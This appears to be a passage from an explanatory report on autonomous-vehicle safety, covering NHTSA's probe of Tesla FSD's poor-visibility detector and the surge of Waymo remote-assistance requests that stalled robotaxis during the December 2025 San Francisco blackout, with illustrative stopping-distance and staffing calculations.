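Tesla has also described an improvement to the cameras themselves. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage, cites an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and its assessment of whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash. Even if the feature works as described, it may help less in fog and dust, which scatter or block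 light before it reaches the camera.

### Crashes missing from the count

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period under investigation. NHTSA lists no driver complaints in the file that opened the engineering analysis, so complaints do not make up for any missing reports. The agency learned of the nine crashes from Tesla, from reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order, and from the media.

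A letter published by Senator Markey's office argues that the most serious crashes may be the most likely to go unrecorded, because Tesla's automated reporting system receives nothing if the impact destroys the equipment that transmits the car's data. The letter refers to reports that this has happened in several fatal crashes, but NHTSA has not made that claim in its documents on this investigation.

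NHTSA could not calculate the detector's failure rate from the nine crashes even if the count were complete. It selected them because something had gone wrong, so they leave out every occasion on which a timely warning prevented a crash. They also do not show how far the cars had driven in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode and for the number of times the detector correctly identified poor visibility, raised a false alarm, missed poor visibility, or correctly gave no alert. The mileage would not show how many miles were driven in poor visibility, but the agency could calculate the miss rate from the detection counts.

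Those counts will only be as accurate as the labels behind them. A person reviewing the footage can easily see that the sun has washed out half the image, but may not be able to tell whether thin dust has hidden a car. Finding such misses requires evidence from outside the original image, such as a radar reading or a later image that shows the car.

### When an impairment hides itself

Strong glare leaves clear evidence in an image because it produces a patch of pixels at maximum brightness. Fog or dust can be harder to detect because distant objects lose contrast gradually, until the image looks like an empty road under a pale sky. NHTSA has asked Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, but Tesla cannot easily identify them from the system's logs because an unrecognised condition produces no entry.

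If FSD is tracking a car 80 metres ahead and the car suddenly vanishes, the most likely explanation is that something has blocked the view. The software can use this clue only if it keeps a record of the car's earlier positions, and Uber's software failed to keep such a record in Tempe. The clue is also unavailable if the cameras never detected the car.

In some of the crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The object detector and the degradation detector use the same cameras, so one bad image can make both fail. Suppose the object detector misses a car in 1% of encounters and the degradation detector misses poor visibility in 1%. If these failures were independent, both would occur in one encounter in 10,000, but because they can have the same cause, both could occur in as many as one in 100. Testing each detector separately would not show how often they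 fail together.

### Radar as an independent check

Radar can provide evidence that cameras cannot, because sunlight does not dazzle it and its radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than visible light does. If radar detects a solid object where the cameras show an open road, that is a reason to suspect the cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced the degradation detector as part of the same change.

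During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the related messages and test records. The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues from the document's title that it almost certainly contains evidence that radar catches hazards that cameras miss.

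Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the change by arguing that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful information. In messages to the editor of Electrek, he accepted that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. But he said no suitable radar existed when Tesla made the decision, a claim that Electrek disputes.

Musk's objection has some merit if the planner must choose between two contradictory readings, because a false radar reading could then make the car brake unnecessarily. The objection is weaker if each sensor also reports its uncertainty, since the planner can then give a doubtful reading less weight. A radar reading too noisy to justify braking could still be good enough to make the car check its cameras or slow slightly.

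### How much warning a driver needs

A warning must be accurate and give the driver enough time to react. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognize a cause of poor visibility after it comes into view, to alert the driver, and to hand over control when it does so. It has also asked for research on drivers' reaction times.

The table gives an illustrative example for a car travelling at 70 mph (31.3 m/s) and braking at 7 m/s², the limit Uber set for its test cars.

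| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises that its cameras are impaired | 1.0 second | 31 metres |
| The system issues an alert | 0.5 seconds | 16 metres |
| The driver looks up, understands the situation and brakes | 2.5 seconds | 78 metres |
| The car brakes to a stop | 4.5 seconds | 70 metres |
| Total | 8.5 seconds | 195 metres |

If the glare hides a stopped car 150 metres ahead, the driver starts braking with 25 metres left and hits it at about 56 mph. If the alert came one second before impact, the driver would hit the car before starting to brake.

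The general formula for the distance is

d = v(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v² / 2a,

where v is the speed, a is the braking rate, and t₁ to t₃ are the times for recognition, alert and reaction. Because both terms grow with speed, slowing down early is very effective. At 50 mph, the total falls from 195 metres to 125, and the driver can stop before reaching the car. FSD could therefore ease off automatically when it first suspects poor visibility, while it gathers enough evidence to justify an alert.

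Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but the car travels farther before the detector raises an alarm. Suppose a detector checks the images once per second and wrongly reports an impairment in 0.1% of checks. It would then raise 3.6 false alarms per hour, enough that many drivers would learn to ignore it. Requiring five positive checks in a row would eliminate most of these, but at 70 mph the car would travel 125 metres between the first check and the fifth.

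NHTSA has asked Tesla to list the changes it has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, along with any resulting increase in missed detections. In a separate case, the agency closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That outcome is a reason to think that some needless slowing may be acceptable in exchange for earlier warnings, though it does not settle whether the visibility detector works.

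The form of the alert also affects how quickly the driver reacts. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is watching the road or a phone could miss a silent message on a screen. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and any safety studies behind the change, but has not concluded that the change made the alert less effective.

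Drivers may also react more slowly if they expect FSD to cope. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk told a user who asked about texting while using FSD that it was allowed "depending on context of surrounding traffic". If drivers believe such statements, they probably take longer to react than the estimated 2.5 seconds.

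### What the regulator requires

NHTSA's letter refers to SAE J3016, an industry standard for describing driving automation, but only to define terms such as "object and event detection and response", which covers monitoring the surroundings and responding to them. The letter does not cite a technical standard that sets a minimum detection rate or warning time for a system like FSD.

The letter instead relies on NHTSA's general powers to investigate possible safety defects. Tesla must answer the agency's questions or face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. For each relevant change to FSD, Tesla must also state whether it intends to file a safety recall and, if not, explain why.

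NHTSA is assessing whether the detector recognises a degraded state and alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond". It does not define sufficient time in seconds, and a single number would not suit every speed. But it has asked for the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Engineers could use these distances to calculate safe speeds. If FSD can detect a stopped car in fog from at most 60 metres away, and starts braking at 7 m/s² after half a second, it can stop in time only below about 57 mph. Such a speed limit would not depend on the driver's reaction time, but FSD would still have to recognise the fog.

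## Waymo's requests for confirmation during the San Francisco blackout

Waymo runs a taxi service with driverless cars. A car that needs a person's judgement has no driver to hand over to, so it has to contact a remote agent over a wireless connection. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that the agents fell behind, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer.

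### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes an unusual arrangement of traffic cones near roadworks. The car may send a human agent a question about which lane the cones close off. The agent can watch live video from the car, rewind it, and see a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can answer the question, and can also propose a path or tell the car to use a particular lane.

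The car's software stays in control and can reject the agent's advice. Waymo told Senator Markey in a February 2026 letter (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the software usually resolves the question before the agent replies. The software does not catch every bad answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

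According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. Neither Waymo nor the six other companies that the senator questioned have published how often their cars ask for help.

### What triggers a request

No public document shows that a calibrated probability triggers these requests. *Remote assistance for an autonomous vehicle in low confidence situations* (Fairfield and Herbach, 2016), a Google patent, describes a car that requests help when its confidence falls below a threshold. *Remote Assistance for Autonomous Vehicles in Predetermined Situations* (Fairfield, Furman and Herbach, 2021), a later Waymo application, describes a car that requests help in situations chosen in advance, which requires no confidence score. A company may patent a method and never use it, so neither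 document shows what triggers requests from the deployed cars.

Waymo's letter says that a car requests confirmation in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", so low confidence can't be the only trigger. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's post about the blackout, explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment. That sounds more like a fixed rule than a threshold on a probability. If it is a fixed rule, better calibration would not reduce the number of requests.

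### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The outage followed a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E and at one point affected 130,000 customers, according to Fortune (2025). The times below come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. One is from Waymo (2026), and the other is the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

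| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
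| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for a reply. Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. The figure shows that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but not how many crossings involved a request or how long the cars waited before crossing.

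### What the figure of over 1,500 counts

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled during the blackout. The number appears to come from Waymo's filing, which reports 1,593 stops, not cars. Waymo had 829 cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so each stopped 1.9 times on average. The Voice of San Francisco also reports that some cars stopped more than once.

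The state defines these stops as lasting at least two minutes, with the car unable to continue without outside help. Waymo says that some of the 1,593 resulted from congestion or other drivers' behaviour rather than dark signals. The total therefore overstates the number of stops at dark signals, but it leaves out waits of less than two minutes and doesn't distinguish a three-minute stop from an hour-long one. Waymo has not disclosed how long the stops lasted. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company initially withheld even their number as a trade secret.

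According to Waymo, the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. The company later told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved cars twice. The city has a similar count of retrievals, at least 63, but it reported in its filing that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

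Waymo and the city also disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours, but the city's records include the car at the substation at 2:20 pm and calls to Waymo's emergency hotline from about 3 pm. Both accounts could be true if something other than dark signals caused the early problems. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the dispatcher was on hold for most of it. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency.

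### One outage, many requests

A company can run a large fleet with few agents if its cars need help at different times. If N cars each send a request every T minutes and an answer takes s minutes, the average number of busy agents is

a = N · s / T.

Suppose a thousand cars each send one request every five hours, and each answer takes one minute. These 200 requests an hour would keep about three agents busy. If the requests arrive independently, a standard queueing model shows that eight agents could answer about 98% of them immediately. If a blackout then causes every car to send a request every ten minutes, the requests would keep a hundred agents busy. Waymo's answers may take less than a minute, which would lower both staffing figures, but the workload would still increase thirtyfold.

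With only eight agents on duty, most of the fleet would soon stop. The agents would answer eight requests a minute, while the cars would initially send about a hundred. After half an hour, about 870 cars would be waiting. Because waiting cars send no new requests, the queue would eventually stop growing, with about 80 cars moving and the other 920 each waiting nearly two hours for an answer. The stoppage in San Francisco was less severe, partly because Waymo's cars crossed many dark traffic signals without requesting confirmation.

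Even perfect calibration would not prevent such a surge. In a fleet of a thousand cars, a forecast that 1% will need help at any given moment is correct on average whether ten cars need help all the time or all thousand need help at once 1% of the time. A small team can handle the first pattern but not the second. KnowNo's guarantee similarly depends on someone being available to answer.

Researchers had studied surges in requests for remote help before the blackout. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) examines how many remote agents a driverless fleet needs when requests arrive in batches. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States under normal conditions, and calculates that 147,000 vehicles could need help simultaneously in an emergency lockdown.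 Waymo's letter says the company bases its staffing on request rates by city and time of day and on projected trips and mileage, but those figures would not predict a substation fire.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so an agent might have to free them in a particular order. Answering each car's request separately makes that difficult.

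### Waymo's changes and the March hearing

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals and introduced a way to mark a region as having a blackout. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said at a city hearing on 2 March that cars notified of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

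This change addresses the common cause of the requests. Suppose one signal in a thousand is out on a normal day, and a car's cameras miss the light of a working signal equally often. When a signal looks dark, the chance that it really is out is only about 50%, so asking makes sense. In a region where 90% of the signals have lost power, the chance is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9999.

One message about the outage can therefore replace hundreds of separate confirmations. (These numbers are illustrative.) But that message does not indicate whether the driver approaching from the left will stop.

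At the hearing, Waymo apologised and accepted responsibility for poor communication with the city. Its representatives agreed that first responders should not have to move its cars. They said the company had trained more hotline staff and improved its ability to add staff in an emergency, but they gave no numbers. They would not say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, or commit to connecting the city's warnings about emergency scenes directly to Waymo's software. A state law due to take effect in July 2026 will require companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

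No comparable blackout appears to have tested the changes since, but other events have immobilised many cars at once. Dozens got stuck in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service after flooded streets stopped several cars (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Neither event shows whether the cars now handle dark signals better, but a message about power cuts would not have helped with either.

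### The case for asking less often

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the traffic jams if Waymo had let them proceed without confirmation. His comments appear in a San Francisco Chronicle article republished as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo's account gives this view some support, since the company says its software usually resolves a request before an agent responds. A request also does more harm when the car is blocking a fire engine.

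A simple rule can take that cost into account. Let p be the probability that crossing without confirmation causes a collision that an agent would have prevented, L the cost of the collision, c the cost of each minute spent waiting, and t the expected wait in minutes. Asking is worthwhile when

pL > ct.

With p = 0.001, L = 1,000 and c = 0.5, a car should ask for confirmation if the expected wait is within two minutes. It should therefore ask on a normal evening, when answers take seconds, but proceed with care when the queue is an hour long. If it ignored the queue's length, it would keep sending requests and make the queue longer.

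The rule depends on a calibrated estimate of p, which may rise in a blackout because streets are dark and some drivers don't stop. At p = 0.01, waiting up to 20 minutes would be justified. A car that still used its normal estimate would proceed in some of the situations where it most needed help. As with the alarms of SAFE and TDQC, requests can be worth making even if most turn out to be unnecessary.

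### Keeping the caution

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the government to require backup remote staff for large failures. In the same Reuters report, which Insurance Journal carried as *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Extra staff would let the cars keep requesting confirmation, but in the example above, more than 90 of the hundred agents would have nothing to do on a normal day. A company could reduce the expense by training other employees to help in emergencies, as long as they could start within minutes.

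Adding agents doesn't help if the cars can't reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that outside experts initially suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. Waymo later blamed the backlog of confirmation requests, but an earthquake could cause a backlog and cut the connection at the same time.

Waymo's cars already look for a safe place to pull over if they lose contact with the human agents. During the blackout, some cars that had sent a request and received no answer stayed where they were. With a time limit, a car could treat a long wait like a lost connection and act without a human. After a minute, say, it would cross if the way was clear and otherwise park. This would work best if the car chose a place to stop before entering the intersection, because a car surrounded by traffic may be unable to reach the kerb.

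A company can also take cars off the road before the queue gets long. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged, but the city received most of its reports after that because the cars still had to finish their trips and get off the streets. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Waymo paused all service in San Francisco ahead of a series of storms in November 2026. Waymo could do this because the storms had been forecast, but a company would have no such warning of a substation fire.
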